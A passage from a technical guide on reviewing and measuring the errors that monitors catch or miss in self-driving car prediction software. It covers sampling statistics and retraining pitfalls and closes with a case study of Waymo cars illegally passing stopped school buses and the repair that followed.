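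Two reviewers then label a share of the cases independently. Suppose they both label 400 flagged predictions. They agree that 45 are hazardous errors and 325 are acceptable, and they disagree about 30. That is 92.5% agreement, but much of it could be luck, because each of them called 85% of the cases acceptable. Two people who labelled at random in these proportions would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

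κ = (0.925 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.71

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Precision is 11% if all 30 disputed cases are acceptable and 19% if all are hazardous. A third person can decide these cases, but the record should keep both original labels. Repeated disputes about the same kind of case suggest that the definition of a hazardous error is unclear.

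Reviewers who know that a case raised an alarm may look harder for an error. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the automated result from the people who check it. Engineers reviewing a car's predictions can mix flagged and unflagged cases in one queue without marking which is which.

The reviewers also assign a cause:

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Example | Next step |
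|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The input was sound but the prediction was wrong | The software mispredicted the path of a towed pickup | Add the case to the known errors of this model version |
| Input | The data were already wrong when they reached the predictor | The camera's clock was 0.1 s behind | Repair the sensor and check other cars |
| Monitor | The prediction was right and the monitor's check was faulty | An outdated map made a correct path look off-road | Correct the check |
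| Unusual world | The prediction was right and the situation was rare | A cyclist really did swerve across two lanes | Keep the case as an acceptable example |

Some cases have two causes. When the Volkswagen stopped for a box with a poster of a car on it, the camera model had misclassified the poster as a truck, and a box in the road is also unusual.

Finally, the reviewer closes the case with a written reason or escalates it. The reviewer escalates a case if it caused harm or nearly did, or if the same error keeps returning. A severity scale makes this decision more consistent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) grades flaws in tests of AI agents on four levels: no evidence, possible, clear but with no effect on the result, and clear with an effect. A version for cars could separate a wrong prediction that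 had no effect on the car from one that changed its path.

### Sorting cases automatically

When there are too many cases to read, software can search and group them. Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps for doing this with AI system logs: state the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, check it against human labels, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a word search to a language model with detailed instructions.

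In one example, researchers wanted to know how often AI agents had refused to do computer-security tasks. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they used a language model instead. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples. This was an easy test, because a single researcher supplied the labels and refusals are fairly explicit. A wrong prediction about a bus is usually harder to recognise. After seeing the results, the researchers also changed the definition of one category and ran the model on the same samples again, so the second run was not an independent check.

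Mohl and colleagues' scanners found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would have been unlikely to find by reading transcripts at random. The scanners missed other flaws, and their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and language models. The human graders could see the scanners' output while labelling the test cases, which may have made their labels agree with the scanners more often. Scanners like these can help reviewers decide which transcripts to read first, but they are not reliable enough to close a case on their own.

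Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use language models to create the categories as well. For each recorded failure, the software works outwards from the moment of failure and keeps a video frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. A vision-language model generates a likely cause from these frames. Another model sorts all the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit.

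Gupta and colleagues tested this on videos of kitchen robots for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. The method recovered all eight, but its explanations of individual failures were less reliable, matching the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones. Language models judged these matches, so the figures are approximate. A category of many similar failures can still be useful when some of the explanations are wrong, but reviewers should not accept an automatic explanation as the cause of a particular case.

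The method also sorted 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses into groups, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes. These groups resemble those in an existing US government classification. People were driving the cars, so the test does not show that the method can recognise a predictor's errors.

The best evidence comes from a simulated indoor robot that kept colliding with obstacles such as featureless walls and thin objects. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 more training samples near these kinds of obstacles and retrained the robot. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, but only to 34% when they collected the same number of samples evenly across the building. They acknowledge that there is no single correct set of categories and that the explanations can be plausible but wrong. The method also starts from known failures, so it cannot find failures that nobody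 noticed.

Residuals can reveal cases that no alarm caught. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, trained a path predictor on recordings from a 640 m stretch of American freeway. They scored each five-second scene by its largest residual for any vehicle at any moment, counting the position error plus half the speed error, and flagged 2,832 scenes. They then described each flagged scene by the maximum, mean and spread of its sideways errors and of its speed errors. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the scenes into four groups:

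- unsteady following
- sudden acceleration or braking
- gradual sideways drift
- abrupt sideways movement

Two simpler detectors had missed 388 of these scenes. One flagged any scene in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding at their current speeds, and the other flagged unusual distances, speeds and accelerations. In one of the missed scenes, a car drifted sideways and the car behind it braked abruptly, but the two were never within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

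Nobody labelled the 388 scenes, so it is unclear how many were dangerous. The anomaly score was weakly related to standard measures of danger, with a rank correlation of at most 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The data come from one freeway. The clusters describe how a prediction went wrong but don't explain why, though they can still save time because a reviewer can watch twenty sudden-braking scenes together and notice what they have in common.

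### Why alarms alone do not give the detection rate

Unlike precision, the detection rate depends on the errors that raised no alarm:

detection rate = 300 / (300 + missed errors)

The share of errors that the monitor caught is 100% if it missed none and 10% if it missed 2,700. The 2,000 flagged cases would look the same either way, so reviewing them cannot distinguish the two. Overall accuracy does not reveal this share either. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a word filter for online comments that was right about nearly 95% of them but removed only a third of the toxic ones.

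The remedy is to review every flagged case and a random sample of the others. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out the statistics for software that searches patient records for a disease, where doctors have to read the full record to know whether the software was right. If N predictions raised no alarm, and reviewers find c errors in a random sample of m of them, then

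estimated missed errors = c × N / m

Suppose reviewers label 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged predictions, using recordings that the car saved at random, and find two hazardous errors. Each labeled prediction represents 998,000 / 5,000 ≈ 200 unflagged predictions, so the monitor missed about 400 hazardous errors. It caught 300, so its estimated detection rate is 300 / 700, or 43%.

An estimate based on two errors is very uncertain. If samples of this size contained 0.24 errors on average, two or more would appear only 2.5% of the time. If they contained 7.22 on average, two or fewer would appear only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the average therefore runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Multiplying by 200 gives about 48 to 1,440 missed errors, which puts the detection rate between 17% and 86%. Tang and colleagues' formula would give 16% to 75%, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable with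 so few errors.

The sample might also have contained no errors, which would make the estimated detection rate 100%. If the monitor really missed 400 errors, this would happen about 14% of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this as a strong upward bias in the estimate, so engineers should always report its confidence interval.

A more precise estimate requires many labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* calculates that reviewers would need to label about 96,000 randomly chosen items to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%. In the car example, the rate of missed errors is about 4 in 10,000, so the same formula gives 240,000 labels. That many labels would narrow the detection rate to between roughly 38% and 48%.

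### Mistakes by the reviewers

One wrong label in the random sample changes the estimated number of missed errors by 200. If one of the two hazardous errors was really acceptable, the estimated detection rate rises from 43% to 60%. If reviewers overlooked a third error, it falls to 33%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which checks a model used to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, took more samples from one group for this reason. With only 15 samples there, a single mislabelled report would have counted as more than 300 reports and dominated the estimate of false positives. For the car, two reviewers should independently label the random sample, even if they can't do this for all flagged cases.

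Reviewers also overlook errors. Suppose they recognise every error among the flagged cases but only 80% of those in the random sample, because they don't expect any there. The two errors they found then represent about 500 missed errors instead of 400, and the detection rate is 37.5%. If they overlooked the same share in both groups, the estimated detection rate would not change, which is another reason to mix flagged and randomly sampled cases in one queue.

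Mohl and colleagues allow for this when they calculate how many transcripts to check before ruling out a flaw rate above 5%. If human graders recognise 80% of flaws, they need about 75 transcripts without a flaw. With a scanner that recognises only 50%, they need about 120. The rule of three gives the same numbers:

3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75

3 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 120

The interval of 17% to 86% also assumes that reviewers drew the 5,000 predictions independently. A 45-second recording of one road user contains 450 predictions, so eleven recordings would supply about 5,000. Both errors could then come from the same moment, and the sample would provide little more evidence than eleven independent observations. Labelling one random prediction from each of many recordings is much more informative.

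### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

Many missed errors may have scores just below the threshold for flagging. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged predictions are in this range. The random sample included 100 of them, and both errors found in the sample were among those 100. The reviewers now label another 1,900 predictions from this range and find 34 more errors.

| Unflagged predictions | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated missed errors |
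|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| Further below | 978,000 | 4,900 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate is now 300 / 660, or 45%. Adding cautious limits for each group gives between 250 and 1,400 missed errors, or a detection rate between 18% and 54%. The extra reviews lowered the top of the interval from 86% to 54%. If the reviewers had chosen the extra 1,900 predictions at random from all the unflagged ones, they would probably have found at most one more error.

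The lower end of the interval has hardly moved, because even with no errors found in 4,900 reviews, there could be almost 900 errors among the 978,000 predictions further below the threshold. If reviewers labelled 20,000 of those predictions and still found no errors, the lower end would rise to about 29%. The usual formula would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 38% to 53%, because it treats a group with no observed errors as having no uncertainty.

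Neyman allocation is a standard way to divide the reviews between groups. It makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to

group size × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of errors in the group. If there are really 360 errors just below the threshold and 40 further down, 30% of the reviews should go to the first group, although it contains only 2% of the unflagged predictions. Reviewers do not know these shares in advance, so they estimate them from a small first sample. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* adds one imaginary error and one imaginary acceptable case to each group, so that a group with no errors in the first sample still gets some reviews.

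In that work's simulations, the best version of this approach needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. On comments from six Reddit communities, it needed 15% to 42% fewer. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the approach helped when the missed cases were concentrated in certain score ranges, but made little difference when the score carried little information about where they were. It will therefore do little to find confident errors, which can have any score.

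### Comparing two detectors

If two monitors ran on the same drives, engineers can estimate the total number of errors from how much the monitors' findings overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses this method, called capture-recapture, for two inspectors who look for defects in the same products.

Suppose monitor A finds 60 hazardous errors, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. A therefore found 30 of B's 50 errors, or 60%. If A also finds 60% of all errors, its 60 errors are 60% of the total:

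total = 60 / 0.6 = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors out of an estimated 100, so about 20 were missed by both. Reviewers only have to label the alarms, which is much less work than labeling a random sample.

The calculation assumes that the monitors find errors independently, meaning that A is just as likely to find an error that B missed as one that B found. Suppose there are another 50 errors that neither monitor finds, because both rely on the predictor's confidence and it was very confident each time. The counts of 60, 50 and 30 stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the monitors have missed 70 errors instead of 20. A standard 95% interval for the total, about 84 to 115, does not include the true total of 150 because it covers only chance variation and not the shared weakness.

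The same problem is well known in public health. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimated total too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of estimating the number of cancer cases from death certificates and hospital discharge records, which are both more likely to include severe cases.

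Engineers should therefore compare detectors that fail for different reasons, such as a radar check and passenger reports. Even then, the estimate may be too low, because both detectors are more likely to catch dramatic errors. It can also be too high. If one detector works mainly by day and the other mainly at night, they will catch few of the same errors even if together they miss very little. An estimate from a random sample does not depend on how the detectors overlap. If it shows many more missed errors than the two-detector estimate, the detectors probably share a weakness.

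### Moving the threshold

Engineers can evaluate a higher threshold using only the reviewed cases, by counting how many of the 300 errors and 1,700 false alarms would still be flagged. To evaluate a lower threshold, they also need labels for cases that raised no alarm.

In the example, lowering the threshold to include the 20,000 predictions just below it would catch about 360 more hazardous errors, or 1.8% of the newly flagged predictions. Precision would fall from 15% to 660 / 22,000 = 3%. With the invented figures from the earlier table, slowing down is justified when the chance of a hazardous error is above 0.2%, and braking to a stop when it is above 10.9%. The engineers could therefore lower the threshold for slowing down and keep the one for braking.

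They would also have to consider how often the alarms would occur. A million predictions about one road user take 28 hours, so 20,000 more alarms would average one every five seconds. A car that slowed down that often would annoy its passengers and confuse the drivers behind it, so each false alarm would do more harm than the table assumes. A better anomaly score might be the only way to catch these errors without too many false alarms.

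### Retraining on reviewed cases

Reviewed cases can also be used to train a failure predictor, but flagged cases are an unrepresentative sample. In the example, 15% of these are hazardous errors, compared with about 0.07% of all predictions. A predictor trained only on flagged cases would overestimate the risk about 200-fold and learn nothing about errors that never raise an alarm. Adding the random sample helps, provided that each of its cases is given a weight of 200, the number of predictions it represents.

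Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026), in *STRAL*, measured what can go wrong when a detector learns from selected cases. Their software decides which security alerts an analyst should see. When its scores began to change, it requested the correct labels for some recent alerts, half of them close to the threshold and half with the highest scores, and updated itself. On the largest of four data streams, the share of important alerts it found rose from 36.1% to 40.3%.

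The improvement was modest because the updated software found 3,000 important alerts that the original had missed, but missed 2,328 of the 5,805 that the original had found. False alarms rose from 1,400 to 3,517. Each update used only the newest labels, which may have contributed to the losses. With the same number of labels chosen at random, the software found 70.2% of important alerts but raised more than twice as many false alarms as with the selected labels. No method of choosing labels was best on every measure.

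Ndichu and colleagues also tried a safeguard that accepted an update only if it did no worse on earlier labelled cases. On this stream it rejected all 71 updates, so performance did not change, and it used 3,550 labels instead of 2,000. On another stream it reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but still missed two errors that had been caught before. The labels in these tests were always immediate and correct, which real reviewers cannot match. Engineers who retrain a monitor should therefore check which individual errors it no longer catches as well as its overall detection rate.

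Repeated updates can also make a monitor gradually less sensitive. If reviewers keep marking a certain kind of alarm as false, the software may learn to suppress it, and reviewers then no longer see the cases where that alarm would have been correct. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that researchers have only partly worked out how to feed analysts' decisions back into detectors without this "suppression drift". Continuing to review a random sample of unflagged cases helps protect against it, since the sample can still include suppressed errors.

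### Keeping unnoticed failures out of the calibration set

A monitor that uses conformal p-values needs a calibration set of acceptable predictions. If this set is filled with recent predictions that nobody complained about, some of them will be unnoticed failures. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that, under realistic conditions, these failures make the monitor raise fewer false alarms than intended. The monitor also misses more anomalies.

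Suppose a calibration set of 999 predictions contains five unnoticed failures, which have the five highest scores. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most 0.005, so at most four calibration scores can equal or exceed the new one. A new prediction therefore raises an alarm only if it scores higher than at least one of the five failures, and the monitor will miss any new failure that scores lower than all of them.

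Bashari and colleagues address this by having people label a limited number of the highest-scoring cases in the calibration set, for example 50, and removing only the confirmed failures. Failures with low scores stay in the set, but they do little harm because they do not raise the threshold. In their experiments on real data, this method caught more anomalies while keeping false alarms under control. Deleting all the highest scores without labeling them would also remove acceptable predictions of rare events, such as the swerving cyclist. The calibration set would then understate how high acceptable predictions can score, and the false-alarm rate would rise above its limit.

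A calibration set made only from predictions that raised no alarm is missing the acceptable predictions with the highest scores. In the example, the 1,700 false alarms are 0.17% of the acceptable predictions. If engineers leave them out and set a new threshold that flags 0.17% of the rest, it will flag about 1,700 more acceptable predictions as well as the original ones, so the false-alarm rate doubles. Engineers should therefore return flagged predictions to the calibration set once reviewers have confirmed that they were acceptable.

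## Investigating an incident and checking the repair

When reviewers escalate a case, an investigator must find out why it happened and, later, whether the repair worked. Many incidents never reach the review queue because no monitor flagged them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

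### From the recording to the cause

Investigators start by preserving data. They suspend automatic deletion, copy the recordings and check the hashes. They also save the exact software release with its settings and map, because a fleet that updates every few weeks may soon have no car running the old version. They request footage from other people's cameras quickly, since the owners may delete it within days. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records to the list, such as who approved a design change and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem.

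Next, investigators build a timeline on a single clock. They can align recordings from two cameras using an event that both captured, such as a bus's stop sign swinging out. The timeline should keep measurements separate from the software's conclusions. For example, "the bus is stationary" may come from the lidar, "the bus is about to leave" from the path predictor, and "this car is in its way" from the software that plans the car's movements.

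Investigators then replay the logged inputs through the same software version. If the replay doesn't reproduce the recorded predictions, something is missing from the record, such as a random seed or a monitor's running total. Some errors appear in only some replays, because small timing differences change the result. If an error appears in 30% of replays, a repair that has no effect on it still has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of passing ten replays in a row. If the error appears in only 10%, that chance is 35%, and investigators need 29 clean replays to bring the chance below 5%.

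Once investigators can reproduce the error, they change the input, the predictor, the map, the threshold and the response one at a time. If the error disappears when they restore the previous predictor, the new predictor was necessary for it. Other elements may also have been necessary, so they should keep testing after they find one. They may also have to change elements in pairs. If a late camera image or a bad map alone would have caused the error, it will remain when they correct only one of them.

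The results should answer four questions, each of which leads to a different repair:

| Question | Main evidence | What to repair if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Was the prediction wrong? | Residual and replay | The predictor or its inputs |
| Did the monitor flag it? | Score, threshold and time of the alarm | The score or the threshold |
| Was the response right? | Planned path and people's actions | The response rule or the instructions to staff |
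| Had earlier flagged cases shown the same pattern? | Review log | The rules for grouping and escalating cases |

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When an American school bus is loading or unloading children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other vehicles must then wait, though the rules for wider and divided roads vary by state. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to wait. The main dates come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and from two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls, while the NTSB, which also investigated the Tempe crash, makes recommendations.

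| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that predicts other road users' intentions in a new way |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause while analysing a rise in such events |
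| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the repair on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of them already updated |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair was adequate |

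Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature predated the August release and had not caused the problem before. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

By this account the failure needed both the new prediction method and the old rule about priority vehicles. Replays could test it in four combinations:

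| Prediction method | Rule about priority vehicles | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The car waits |
| New | Old | The car sometimes drives on |
| Old | Repaired | The car waits |
| New | Repaired | The car waits |

Waymo has not published such replays. Its repair changed the rule so that getting out of a vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus with its signals on. This is a sensible change because the car should then wait even when its prediction about the bus is wrong.

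The recall report contains answers to some of the four questions. The cars incorrectly classified themselves as being in the way. Their response would have been wrong even if they had been in the way, because a driver has to wait until the signals stop. Waymo credits "field monitoring" with finding the 22 September event, which led to no citation, but describes no alarm in the car. Waymo's engineers used a pattern in earlier cases to find the cause. The repair was complete 56 days after the first known event. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, based on the roughly two million miles a week given in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

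A media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta prompted NHTSA's investigation. On 22 September, the car stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front and down its left side, near children who were getting off. Waymo's first known event was on the same day, but neither document says whether the two events are the same. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. If so, the car lacked information about the signals, which is a different problem from misjudging what the bus will do.

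### What the bus-mounted cameras supplied

Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software sends suspected violations to the camera company, whose staff filter them. The district's police then decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner.

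The bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a district police official says that staff reviewed the footage because of the Atlanta event, and only then discovered how serious the violations were. The footage let staff count events from weeks earlier. It also shows whether the stop arm was out and where the children were, without relying on Waymo's sensors. It does not record what the car's software predicted, so it cannot establish the cause.

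The footage suggests that Waymo's explanation is incomplete. The cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore have no explanation in the recall report. Some may have come from another fault, because the recall covers cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved off, whereas Austin's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all.

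Before counting an event against a repair, an investigator would also have to check which software version the car was running. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, cites five violations that occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. It concludes that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". But the last of the five violations was on 14 November, and Waymo was still installing the repair until the 17th, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software.

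This objection does not apply to later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three in December and one on 12 January, when every affected car had the repair.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of the January event. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A sixth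 vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The car's first response was correct, and the question it sent shows that the software had detected its own uncertainty. The question was in effect an alarm, but a person wrongly dismissed it by answering that there was no active school bus, and the car then moved off. The November repair could not prevent this because it dealt with cars that move off to avoid impeding a bus.

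To find out why the worker said no, investigators need the images as they appeared on the worker's screen. The lights may have been hard to see in the video, or the worker may have answered carelessly. A replay should include the answer as an input, so that investigators can change it to "Yes" or withhold it and see whether the car would have kept waiting. They can also test whether the car had enough evidence of its own to reject the answer.

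Waymo told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its software can reject suggestions from remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the senator's office, argues that the January event casts doubt on this assurance. The event at least proves that the car does not reject every dangerous suggestion. The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff. Delays that short are unlikely to explain the event, because the car had already waited while several vehicles passed. The office's question about whether the worker had a US driving licence remains unanswered, but Waymo says its overseas staff are the ones who need only a local licence.

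### The query of November 2026

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened its new query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could then demand a new or wider recall, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the repair failed.

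Several facts are established. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses, a software release introduced one of the causes, and violations continued after the repair. A remote worker's wrong answer preceded one of them. None of the public documents on these events reports an injury to a child. (A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but that event did not appear to involve a school bus.)

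The causes of most of the later events are still unknown. It is also unknown whether the original fault has come back in any form, or how often the cars now pass a stopped bus when they encounter one. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin events.

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than people do. In January its chief safety officer said that the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and that none of the events in question had involved a collision (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November the company told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

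In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disputes the comparison with human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars' record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse. Neither side's claim can be checked without knowing how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers each encountered. The district's police point to another difference, which is that about 98% of the people cited in the autumn term were not cited again. Many cars in a fleet can each make the same error once, but because they share software, one citation should be enough to start a correction in all of them.

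### Whether to keep driving during the repair

Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. The company considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

For other faults, the company did restrict its cars while it worked on a permanent repair. When they risked driving into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice. In another recall, concerning cars that entered closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Koopman lists less drastic options for the buses, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online tracking apps to avoid buses.

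The cost rule from the section on thresholds also applies here. A pause causes a known loss of service. Its benefit depends on the probability that the repair has failed, which is hard to judge when the repair is new. A company can therefore decide in advance how many encounters without a problem it needs before it lifts a restriction.

### Could the fall be chance?

Suppose a fleet had 12 events in 1.0 million miles before a repair and 4 events in 0.5 million miles after it. The rate would have fallen by a third, from 12 to 8 events per million miles.

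If the repair changed nothing, the 16 events are spread over 1.5 million miles at random, and each has a probability of 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 of falling in the second period. The probability that four or fewer do so is

p = Σ C(16, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹⁶⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, 4

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 16. The five terms are 0.002, 0.012, 0.046, 0.107 and 0.173, so p ≈ 0.34. A useless repair would be followed by a fall at least this large about one time in three.

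The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 16% to 220% of the old one, so the data are compatible with a very good repair and with one that made things worse. With 12 events before the repair, p would have been below 0.05 only if the engineers had seen at most one event in the half million miles after it.

More driving after the repair helps only to a limited extent, because there were few events before the repair and engineers can't go back and collect more. Even if the cars drove far enough to show that the new rate is exactly 8 per million miles, an old rate of 8 would still have produced 12 or more events in the first million miles 11% of the time. To detect a modest improvement, engineers have to count something more frequent than violations, such as every time the car begins to move while a stop arm is out, even if it brakes again immediately.

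The starting period also matters because companies tend to begin repairs after a bad spell, which is often followed by a better one anyway. If a fleet has a constant rate of 8 events per million miles and drives a million miles a month, there is a 76% chance that at least one month in a year has 12 or more. A repair made after that month would appear to work even if it did nothing. Waymo's case is less exposed to this error because its engineers traced the fault to a particular release, so the fair starting point is the day each car received it.

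A gradual rollout allows a better comparison, provided that the company did not update the cars in one city first. Between 5 and 17 November, cars with and without the repair were driving in the same weeks, so school holidays and publicity affected both groups. However, twelve days will rarely produce enough violations for a firm conclusion, since Austin had averaged 1.5 a week.

### Exposure

Miles are a poor measure of exposure when the danger arises only near a stopped school bus. Suppose much of the driving after the repair took place in the school holidays. The same 12 and 4 events then give different results, depending on what the engineers divide by:

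| Measure of exposure | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miles | 12 in 1.0 million | 4 in 0.5 million | −33% |
| Miles on school days | 12 in 0.8 million | 4 in 0.2 million | +33% |
| Encounters with stopped buses | 12 in 6,000 | 4 in 1,600 | +25% |

The apparent improvement was due to the calendar. The rate per encounter is the best of the three, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

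Changes in routes can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company's cars wrongly pass 1% of the buses they meet on wide undivided roads and 0.1% of those on other streets. If half of these encounters are on wide roads, the overall rate is 0.55%. If the company then moves most of its cars elsewhere and the share falls to a tenth, the rate drops to 0.19% with no change to the software. Avoiding difficult roads does reduce risk, but the rate will rise again if the cars return to them. Engineers should compare the rates for each type of road separately.

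### Changes in reporting

The number of reported incidents depends partly on how closely people are watching for them. Suppose witnesses report a third of all incidents before a problem becomes known and two thirds afterwards. If a repair cuts the true number from 36 to 18, the number of reports stays at 12.

Austin's cameras largely avoid this problem because they covered every bus before and after the repair. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing a violation. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, but this is reassuring only if someone there would have documented any that occurred.

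Austin's citations therefore allow a rough check of the repair. The cameras recorded 19 violations by 14 November 2025. The total had reached 25 by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so at most six came after the repair was complete. If about three weeks of the later period were holidays, each period contains roughly 13 weeks of school. With equal exposure, six or fewer of the 25 violations would fall in the later period by chance less than 1% of the time. This supports Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" in Austin, unless the cars met far fewer buses after November. The later violations also confirm that the repair did not fully solve the problem.

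Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which would be stronger evidence if the count is complete. At the winter rate of six in 13 weeks, Austin alone would have issued about nine more in 20 further weeks of school, and the chance of it issuing none would be about 1 in 10,000. But only Waymo has vouched for the count, and a lack of citations outside Austin may mean a lack of cameras.

These figures can be reconciled with NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair, because the period since November 2025 is long and the agency's count covers other cities. Suppose the cars met four times as many stopped buses after the repair as before it. If the rate of incidents per encounter had not changed, 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. A share of 55% would mean the rate had dropped by about 70%, while a share of 90% would mean it had more than doubled. NHTSA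 has published neither the number of encounters nor the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell or rose.

### Looking for new errors

A repair can replace one error with another. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles had a purpose, and a car that moves less readily after the repair might block a bus that is actually leaving. Engineers should therefore replay ordinary encounters as well as the failures, and count how often the repaired software waits when it should go.

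Investigators should also check events that look like the opposite error. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to drive the car away. The Texas Tribune does not connect this with the school-bus repair, and the two may be unrelated. An engineer with access to the logs could test whether the repair was the cause by replaying the scene with the old rule.

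Investigators should also replay the incident through the monitor. If the monitor still raises no alarm, it will miss the next fault of the same kind. A simple rule could flag every case in past and future logs where a car moves forward within, say, 20 m of an extended stop arm. This would count violations without waiting for a citation, but only those where the car had detected the arm.

### Hindsight bias

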